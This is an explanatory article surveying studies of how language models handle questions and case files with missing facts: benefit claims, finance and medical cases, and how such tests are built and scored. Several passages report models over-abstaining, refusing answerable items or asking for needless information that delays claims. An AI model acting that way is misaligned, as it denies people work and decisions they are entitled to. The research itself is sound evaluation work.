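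In one of their examples, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and the worker quits within a week. The local rate for the job is $32 to $38. To qualify, the worker must have objected to the cut and not accepted the new terms, and the cut must have been unreasonable. The description doesn't mention an objection. The worker may have complained and refused the new rate, or may have accepted it and then left for another reason.

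The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. They gave all four the relevant law and official guidance. In the first prompt, they asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention deferring. They tried a second prompt on three of the systems, with instructions to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to specify what was needed. The table shows how often each system gave the right answer.

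| System | Complete cases, first prompt | Facts missing, first prompt | Complete cases, told to defer | Facts missing, told to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

With the first prompt, Sonnet classified the claimant as ineligible in 94 of the 139 cases with missing facts (68%), although none of these cases contained a disqualifying fact. It deferred in only 8%, so it must have approved most of the remaining quarter.

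Asking for a clear determination discourages deferring, so these first results show what the systems do when nobody mentions missing facts, not what they are capable of. With the second prompt, GPT 5.2 became good at deferring but did so too often, while Sonnet still decided more than half of the cases it should have left open. The instruction to use only the text worked much better in Mohammadi's study, probably because it is easier to see that a page doesn't cover a topic than that a file lacks one legal requirement.

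Newer models have a similar problem when a legal authority is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) removed the correct holding (the legal rule a court settled on) from a list of options. GPT-6 Luna Decisions still picked one of the wrong holdings 60.8% of the time. Another model, Jev, did so 30.1% of the time, but it abstained on 26.2% of the questions that did list the correct holding.

### Why one missing fact is harder to notice than four

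Almost all the systems that Afane and colleagues tested with the first prompt scored below 35% when critical facts were missing. GPT 5.2 had the best result, 70% on cases that lacked four facts. Sonnet and NotebookLM were right 7% of the time on cases that lacked only one fact.

A case with one missing fact is harder to recognize as incomplete than a case with four. It looks almost exactly like a complete case because the remaining facts usually fit together into a plausible story, and a reader will notice the gap only by checking each legal requirement against the file.

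There are also more chances to notice something when more is missing. Suppose a system notices each missing fact with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it notices at least one of k missing facts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system notices a gap in 70% of cases that lack four facts, and is equally likely to notice each missing fact independently, its chance of noticing any one of them is about 26%. It would therefore miss the gap in about three quarters of cases that lack only one fact. Real gaps aren't independent or equally obvious, but the calculation shows why a good score on very incomplete files is weak evidence of how a system will do on nearly complete ones.

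### A checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues propose a remedy called SPEC, which makes a model look for gaps before it decides. It divides the work into three steps, each with its own instructions. The first step lists the requirements in the official guidance. The second marks each requirement either as satisfied, quoting the supporting passage, or as unaddressed. The third reviews this work and judges whether any unaddressed requirement could change the outcome. If so, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the information it needs.

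With Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right on 89% of the cases with missing facts, compared with 44% when the same model was only told to defer. On complete cases, SPEC was also right 89% of the time, one percentage point lower than the model with those instructions. The other drawback is the computation, since each claim requires several model calls.

The separate steps seem to matter. Without an independent reviewer, accuracy fell to 70% on cases with missing facts and 85% on complete ones. The researchers also tested five other prompting methods with GPT 5.2. Adding a request to look for missing facts raised these methods' accuracy on incomplete cases to between 84% and 96%, but lowered it on complete cases to between 50% and 74%.

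The test suits a checklist particularly well, because the researchers removed facts that the law or guidance requires, and SPEC builds its checklist from that same law and guidance. They acknowledge that real files are messier, since a claimant and an employer may contradict each other or an answer may be too vague to use.

Afane and colleagues cite a study in which human adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims, and they expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in practice. That is likely for its advantage over systems that aren't told to defer, but not over GPT 5.2 when it is told to. If 87% of files lacked a necessary fact, GPT 5.2 would be right on about 87% of all files (0.87 × 90% + 0.13 × 68%). SPEC would be right on 89%, so its lead would shrink from nine points on the test to two.

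### Rejecting an answer without knowing what is missing

SPEC's list of open requirements is useful because it identifies the missing facts that somebody then has to obtain. A system that defers without identifying them is much less help. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the ability to defer separately from the ability to identify what is missing. They took English and Chinese questions from study materials for finance and accounting exams and removed a premise needed to reach a single answer, such as the valuation method or the accounting standard. In one version of the test, they also replaced the option marked as correct with "none of the above", which became the right answer.

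A model can choose "none of the above" without detecting that a premise is missing. One question originally stated that a bond's yield would fall by 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point). The revised question removed this figure and asked for the size of the fall, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 as the options. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25, with a stated confidence of 85. When "none of the above" replaced 25, the model wrote that it couldn't answer the question, then chose 20 anyway. If it had still assumed 25, it would have chosen "none of the above" because 25 wasn't listed, and the answer would have been marked right despite relying on a made-up premise.

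Dai and colleagues therefore also checked whether each model's explanation identified the missing premise. The table shows the results on the English questions for four of the eight models.

| Model | Chose "none of the above" | Identified the missing premise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 20.7% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3% | 29.2% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7% | 8.4% |
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5% | 42.5% |

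The four models appear about equally reliable from their answers alone, but they differ in how often they reject a question for the right reason. At most about a quarter of GPT-OSS-120B's rejections were for the right reason, and on the Chinese questions it identified the missing premise only 1.1% of the time. Fin-R1-7B, a small model trained for financial reasoning, did best, with up to half of its rejections made for the right reason. A financial adviser using one of the other models would often find out that a question had no answer, but not what to ask the client.

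### A missing fact that the model could look up

Some systems can look up a missing fact themselves. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two models tables of five candidates and asked whether exactly one candidate qualified. One field for a rival of the leading candidate read NOT_SUPPLIED, and its value could change the answer. The prompt stated that NOT_SUPPLIED meant unknown, not false, and prohibited guessing. It also gave the field's location and allowed the model one call to look up the value.

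Qwen3-32B named a candidate without checking in 33 of 512 responses, or about 6%. Gemma 4 31B checked every time. In an earlier experiment, Qwen failed to check in 21 of 64 cases, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

In one response, Qwen noted that the missing value might make a second candidate qualify, but then excluded that candidate because it couldn't confirm that the value was "YES". The prompt had explicitly ruled out this closed-world reading. The response fits the explanation that models sometimes detect a gap and answer anyway.

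Bronder then added a reply from the lookup tool to each of the 33 conversations. Qwen withdrew its answer all 33 times when the reply showed that the answer was wrong, and kept it all 33 times when the reply supported it. Qwen never changed its answer when the reply contained no value, so the evidence, not the extra turn, caused the withdrawals.

In the experiment with 64 cases, checking only whether answers were correct would have missed 11 of Qwen's 21 unsupported answers, because those 11 happened to be right. A separate program detected all 21 without knowing the correct answers, by testing whether different values for the missing field would change the result. It then supplied the missing value, and Qwen corrected the 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones.

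The tables were artificial, and every missing value was labeled and in a known place. If the worker's objection is missing from an unemployment file, no field marks it NOT_SUPPLIED, so a similar program would first need a list of the facts the decision requires. Failures may also be hard to reproduce. Qwen failed on 31 prompts in the main experiment, but on 29 of them it failed in only one of two attempts.

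### Asking patients for missing details

Doctors can rarely look up everything they need, so they ask the patient. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) used 50 fictional patients to test whether models also ask for missing information. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of a patient's record, without revealing how much was hidden. At each stage the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more detail or refer the case to a clinician.

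GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more information 80% of the time when it had a quarter of the record, and still asked half the time when it had the full record. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the record.

Qwen's requests at the last stage weren't necessarily mistakes. It hadn't been told that the record was complete, and a doctor might reasonably want a detail that the dataset lacks. The study has no agreed standard for when a model should ask, so it can't show which of the three models behaved best.

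In 105 situations where Qwen had asked for more information, the researchers compared revealing the detail it chose with revealing one at random. Qwen went on to give a diagnosis 68% of the time after its chosen detail and 57% after a random one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Those diagnoses were right 65% of the time after a chosen detail and 67% after a random one. Choosing the detail may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but there is no sign that it made the diagnoses more accurate.

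Models seem to respond to signs of danger more readily than to missing information. Handler and colleagues tested models on questions that lacked context. The models gave premature guidance 5% to 36% of the time when the question suggested an emergency, and far more often when it didn't. A patient who describes a serious problem in mild terms is therefore more likely to get advice too early.

A patient's request can also lead a model to stop looking for information. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which uses simulated patients, GPT-6 Sol stayed focused when a patient asked it to, but it didn't obtain some of the patient's missing history. When another version of the patient volunteered details, including uncorrected long-sightedness, the model used them.

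### Which way the errors go

A system that treats an unproven requirement as failed, as Sonnet mostly did with the first prompt, can leave an unemployed person without income. If it instead treats the requirement as met, it can pay someone who doesn't qualify. The public then bears the cost, and so does the claimant if the agency later demands the money back.

Treating a missing fact as "no" can lead to approval or refusal, depending on how the rule is written. If a benefit requires that the worker objected to a pay cut, and the record doesn't mention an objection, the benefit is refused. If a drug is safe only for patients without a certain allergy, and the record doesn't mention the allergy, the drug is approved, and a patient with an unrecorded allergy may receive it. A count of approvals and refusals therefore doesn't show how a system treats missing facts unless we also know what the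 rules require.

Medical scores make the problem easy to work through. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses the CHADS₂ score, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older add one point each, and a previous stroke adds two. A total of two or more means high risk.

An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already has two points, so the risk is high whatever else is missing. If an 80-year-old has none of the other one-point conditions and their file doesn't show whether they have had a stroke, the score is either one or three, so the risk can't be determined from the file. In general, if the lowest possible score is L, the highest is H and the threshold is T, the file is enough to determine whether the risk is high when L ≥ T or H < T.

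The researchers tested eight models on 16 such scoring systems, giving each model only the systems it could explain correctly. "Unable to determine" was always one of the options. GPT-5.2 chose it in only 11% of the cases where it was the correct answer, or 57% when asked to reason step by step. When the models reasoned step by step, 82% of their mistakes came from filling in missing values, mostly by treating a finding that the file didn't mention as absent. For the second 80-year-old, this would give a score of one and could hide a high risk of stroke.

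In another 14% of the mistakes, the models treated the missing information itself as decisive. They either declined to answer when the known facts were enough or chose the more serious verdict as a precaution. Declining to answer can delay treatment that a patient clearly needs, while choosing the more serious verdict can lead to unnecessary treatment.

Prompts can change which error is more common. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, asked three fairly small models about items missing from a record. The correct answer was "no" if the record fully covered the question and "unknown" if it didn't. By default, the models wrongly answered "no" for 37% to 76% of the records that didn't fully cover the question and "unknown" for 1% to 22% of those that did. When the researchers explained the rule to Qwen3.5-9B and had it review its answer, false "no" answers fell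 from 37% to 9%, but false "unknown" answers rose from 22% to 42%.

When a system has to act, a false "unknown" can lead it to ask for information it doesn't need. Belardinelli and colleagues also gave their six models a version of the task where they had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. When a complete record justified denial, five of the models asked for more information 21% to 46% of the time. An unnecessary question usually harms an individual applicant less than a wrongful denial does. But fact-finding is already the main bottleneck in unemployment claims, so a system that asks too often can delay payments to many other people.

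## What a test score says about the reliability of a model's inferences

A model's score on "not given" items depends partly on how researchers wrote the items and marked the replies. An agency comparing scores to choose a model for processing benefit claims would also need to know how many of its own files are missing information before it could judge how far to trust a definite answer.

### How researchers make "not given" items

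*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that set the pattern for later tests. Paid online workers wrote 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraph didn't answer. Each question had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, which the paragraph doesn't give, but a careless reader may answer with the name of the Act.

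About half of the wrong answers to SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, from both people and computer systems, exactly matched the tempting answer. Questions that the researchers made unanswerable automatically, by pairing them with a different paragraph or swapping words, were much easier. The best system scored at least 15 points higher on tests with those questions than on SQuAD 2.0.

Other researchers start with an answerable question and delete or weaken a fact. In a problem from Tong and colleagues, a maths contest has ten questions, with points added for right answers and subtracted for wrong ones. Olivia attempted all ten and scored 29. The question is how many she got right, but the point values are missing. If a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2, she got seven right. If the values are 4 and 7, she got nine right. On items like this, a model may fill in a typical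 value, or reproduce the original one if the complete problem was in its training data.

A test built only by deletion misses the errors that planted premises cause, especially when the premise supplies a number the model can use. Adding an explicit third option, such as "Unknown", can make models abstain even when the text settles the answer. In *MuSeToM* (2026), a test about changes in story characters' beliefs, four models wrongly answered that a belief had changed on 41.7% of the hard items where it hadn't. With an option for insufficient information, this fell to 35.0%. But on items where the belief had changed, correct answers fell further, from 76.7% to 59.2%. A test with only items where the belief hadn't changed would have missed this second drop.

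### The same models on different tests

These choices can reverse a ranking. The table shows how often three small models gave a definite answer that the source didn't support when Madiraju either asked for a missing fact or planted it as a premise.

| Model | Word problem, fact asked for | Word problem, fact asserted | Passage, fact asked for | Passage, fact asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 26.7% | 2.0% | 28.0% |
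| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 43.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 27.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Gemma looks by far the most careful of the three models in the first column, but it is the only one that fills any gaps in the last column. Testing the models only by asking for facts missing from passages would show almost no difference between them.

A model's score also depends on how much text it is given. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their source texts in 176 ways, for example by removing information or adding a contradiction. Claude-4-Sonnet refused for the right reason on 73.0% of the items it should have refused when each question came with a single passage, and on 36.1% when each came with several documents.

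### Paired items

A paired item has one version with the needed premise and one without. Comparing a model's answers to the two versions can show whether it responds to the missing premise or just tends to answer "not given".

In the Arctic science test by Wilcox and colleagues, removing the right answer from the listed options raised Claude Fable 5.1's abstention rate by 10.8 percentage points, from 36.1% to 46.9%. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose by only 2.5 points, from 48.5% to 51.0%, an increase small enough to be chance. If the two conditions weren't compared, Sonnet would seem slightly more careful, because it abstained more often when no listed answer was right.

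Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. They paired each puzzle with a copy that lacked the example the most questions seemed to depend on. In a puzzle about Pali, for instance, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. They prompted the models to rely only on the examples and to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't answer.

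Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained or gave no output on 13 of the original puzzles and 15 of the altered ones, with only four puzzles in both groups. After the deletions, it stopped answering 11 puzzles and started answering nine others. These changes nearly cancel out, so there is little sign that the deletions caused them or that the model detected any deletions.

### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

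A model can abstain correctly for a bad reason, as many did on the finance questions. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives an example from mathematics. A positive number x satisfies cos(arctan(x)) = x, and the task is to find x² + y. The equation determines x² (about 0.618), but y is never defined. A model that replies "I don't know" and asks for more information about x is right to abstain, but it would send the user looking for information that isn't missing.

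For unanswerable questions, Liang and colleagues therefore report how often a model abstains and how often it both abstains and identifies the missing information. Another model scores the explanations by comparing them with reference explanations written by DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the models tested, which may have given it an advantage.

Scoring the reasoning can also separate a failure to identify a missing premise from a failure to abstain once it is identified. After Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises, the model identified the gap in 77.8% of unanswerable questions but abstained on only 63.6%. A score based on final answers would combine the two failures, which may need different remedies.

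### Errors in the answer key

Some items labelled "not given" do have an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and found that 7% were answerable. Suppose a model fills 3% of real gaps and correctly answers all the mislabelled items. Its measured false-commitment rate would be

0.07 + 0.93 × 0.03 = 0.098

or about 10%, more than three times the true rate. Small differences between good models may therefore come from the answer key.

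Labels on answerable items can be wrong too. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed yes/no questions that already had official answers. They marked 9% of the questions from one dataset and 13% from another as unanswerable. One question was whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but its passage doesn't mention Australia. A model that correctly answered "not given" there would lose a point for over-abstention.

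Researchers can discard disputed items, but the scores then measure performance only on clear cases, while users also ask questions on which careful readers would disagree. For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), three analysts reviewed 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora, and the researchers kept only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable.

Expert review also has limits. Majmudar and Filatova point out that after an example is deleted from a puzzle, a specialist who already knows the language can't easily tell whether the remaining examples are enough to solve it. They instead treated a question as unanswerable if it needed a word that appeared only in the deleted example. But a solver may be able to reconstruct a missing word from parts that occur elsewhere. When Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 were asked whether the altered puzzles were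 still solvable, Gemini's answers matched the rule on 33 of the 46 puzzles that were unsolvable under it, and GPT-5.4's matched on 23.

Muhamed and colleagues used several models to check their test items and accepted an item only if all of them approved it. On one dataset, models approved 91.0% of the items they had written and 82.1% of those written by other models. A human expert still rejected about 7% of a sample of the accepted items from one dataset and 12% from the other.

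### Errors in marking

Even when the labels are right, each reply must still be scored as an abstention or an answer. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "cannot be determined". Madiraju checked 40 responses by hand and found that the first version of the scoring rule missed some definite answers. It missed them in 21.3% of the items with a usable premise but only 4.0% of those with an inert one, which made the difference between the two conditions look smaller than it was. In another experiment, an uneven error like this could make two conditions look different when they aren't.

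A language model can judge replies with more flexible wording, but the scores depend on its standards. Mohammadi had two models judge the same replies to the default prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that Haiku handled 54% of the question parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 put the figures at 30% and 32%, so Haiku no longer had a lead.

Some standard measures penalise a model for correctly saying that it doesn't have the information. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, software that calculates what share of a reply's statements the source supports. It counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, because the source didn't contain that statement. None of the 20 replies in the comparison got a perfect score, although Mohammadi had found nothing wrong with five of them.

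### From error rates to reliability

A user who receives a definite answer wants to know how likely it is to have support in the text. The false-commitment rate doesn't tell them this on its own, because it covers only questions with a gap. Let

- g be the share of questions with a gap
- f be the false-commitment rate
- c be the share of answerable questions that the model answers.

The model gives unsupported answers to a share gf of all questions, and it answers a further share (1 − g)c that the text does settle. The unsupported share of its definite answers is therefore

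u = gf / (gf + (1 − g)c)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions have a gap. With no instruction to use only the text, Llama 3.1 8B had a false-commitment rate of about 90% and answered nearly every answerable question. At those rates, it would give about 180 unsupported answers and 800 supported ones, so about 18% of its definite answers would be unsupported. With the instruction, its false-commitment rate fell to 6%, and it answered 93% of the answerable questions. It would then give 12 unsupported answers and 744 supported ones, so 1.6% of its definite answers would be unsupported.

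The result depends heavily on g, as the table shows for the same two sets of rates.

| Share of questions with a gap | Unsupported answers, f = 0.9 and c = 1 | Unsupported answers, f = 0.06 and c = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 6.1% |
| 87% | 85.8% | 30.2% |

About half of SQuAD 2.0's test questions are unanswerable, so an overall score on it could be a poor guide to how a model would do in a service where one question in 20 is unanswerable. The score could also greatly overstate a model's reliability on unemployment claims, where adjudicators in one study sought more facts 87% of the time. If the model's error rates stayed the same, nearly a third of its decisions on such claims would be unsupported, even with the instruction.

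A test's mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can also reward the wrong level of caution. A program that always abstained would score 48.9 out of 100 on the SQuAD 2.0 test. For NewsQA, an earlier dataset, people wrote questions after reading only a summary of each article, and 9.5% of the questions were unanswerable, so the same program would score 9.5. If developers set a model's threshold for abstaining to get the best score on a test where half the questions are unanswerable, the model may abstain too often where fewer are.

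Rewriting the formula as odds separates the model from its setting:

u / (1 − u) = g / (1 − g) × f / c

The first factor depends on the questions people ask, and the second on the model's behaviour. If a model starts abstaining at random on half of all questions, f and c both halve, so f/c stays the same and the model's definite answers are no more reliable than before.

In the Arctic results, Claude Sonnet 5 abstained often, but this barely made its remaining answers more reliable. If half the questions had no right answer listed, about 49% of Sonnet's definite answers would be to those questions, compared with about 50% for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained. ChatGPT Astra, which abstained most often, would do somewhat better, at 41%.

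The formula can overestimate reliability because it counts every definite answer to an answerable question as supported. But a model can misread the text or add an unsupported claim to a supported answer.

It also assumes that f stays the same when the questions change. With the default prompt, Haiku filled 40% of the gaps in Mohammadi's scenario about family rights and 97% in the one about automating job applications. Gaps in real questions also differ from those that researchers create by deleting a fact. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 unanswerable questions in six languages. Some had false premises or were too vague to interpret, and others needed information from a different page. An agency would therefore do better to label a sample of its own files and measure g, f and c on those.

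### Unsupported answers that are true

An unsupported answer can still be true. Suppose that 120 of Llama's 180 unsupported answers happen to be right, and that all 800 supported ones are too. Then about 6% of the 980 definite answers (60) are false, but about 18% (180) are unsupported. A test that counted only false answers would miss two thirds of the unsupported ones.

Those 120 right answers don't show that the model can handle missing premises. A model that always assumes 5 points for a right answer and 2 off for a wrong one will answer that Olivia got seven questions right. That answer is correct under those rules, but the model would give the same answer to the same problem if the contest used the other values, and it would be wrong. If the test happens to use the values the model assumes, the score will be high for a reason that may not apply elsewhere.

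Other missing premises, such as that rye contains gluten, are much safer to assume. But we can trust an answer based on one because the premise is well established, and a high score on a reading test would add no evidence for the premise.

Majmudar and Filatova looked for correct answers that the examples couldn't support. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash had labeled an altered version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, it scored 70% on the original and 90% on the altered version. Its training data may have included the published solution or information about the language.

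This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each score covers a whole puzzle and a deletion usually affects only some of the questions. The researchers ran each version only once, so Gemini could have lost points on the affected questions and gained points on others by chance. Scores for the affected questions alone would be a better test.

### Repeated tries and close variants

A model that leaves a gap unfilled once may fill it the next time. Two models can both have a false-commitment rate of 6% but fail differently. The first might always fill the same six gaps out of 100 and no others, while the second might have a 6% chance of filling any gap on each try. If a test requires four correct responses in a row on each item, the first model will pass 94% of the items and the second about 78% (0.94⁴).

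Running the second model several times and taking the most common verdict would remove most of its errors, but the first model would make the same mistakes every time. A single try per item can't distinguish the two models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. These models could nearly always do the task, but someone relying on them for many similar cases would see more failures than the single-try score suggests.

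The 86% isn't an estimate of how well models recognise missing premises. Questions with false premises were one of the starting points for the exam, but errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one model had got wrong in four tries, so failures are probably more common on the exam than on easy questions in general.

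The same method would suit "not given" items. Variants could change the names, reorder the sentences or replace a question about the missing premise with one that asserts it, while still leaving the premise out of the text. Each variant would also need a version that includes the premise, since a model that always abstained would otherwise get a perfect consistency score.

Repeating a test on one day may not show whether a model's answers are stable. Mohammadi found that a model set to minimise randomness gave the same verdicts on one case in nine of ten runs, then gave the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.
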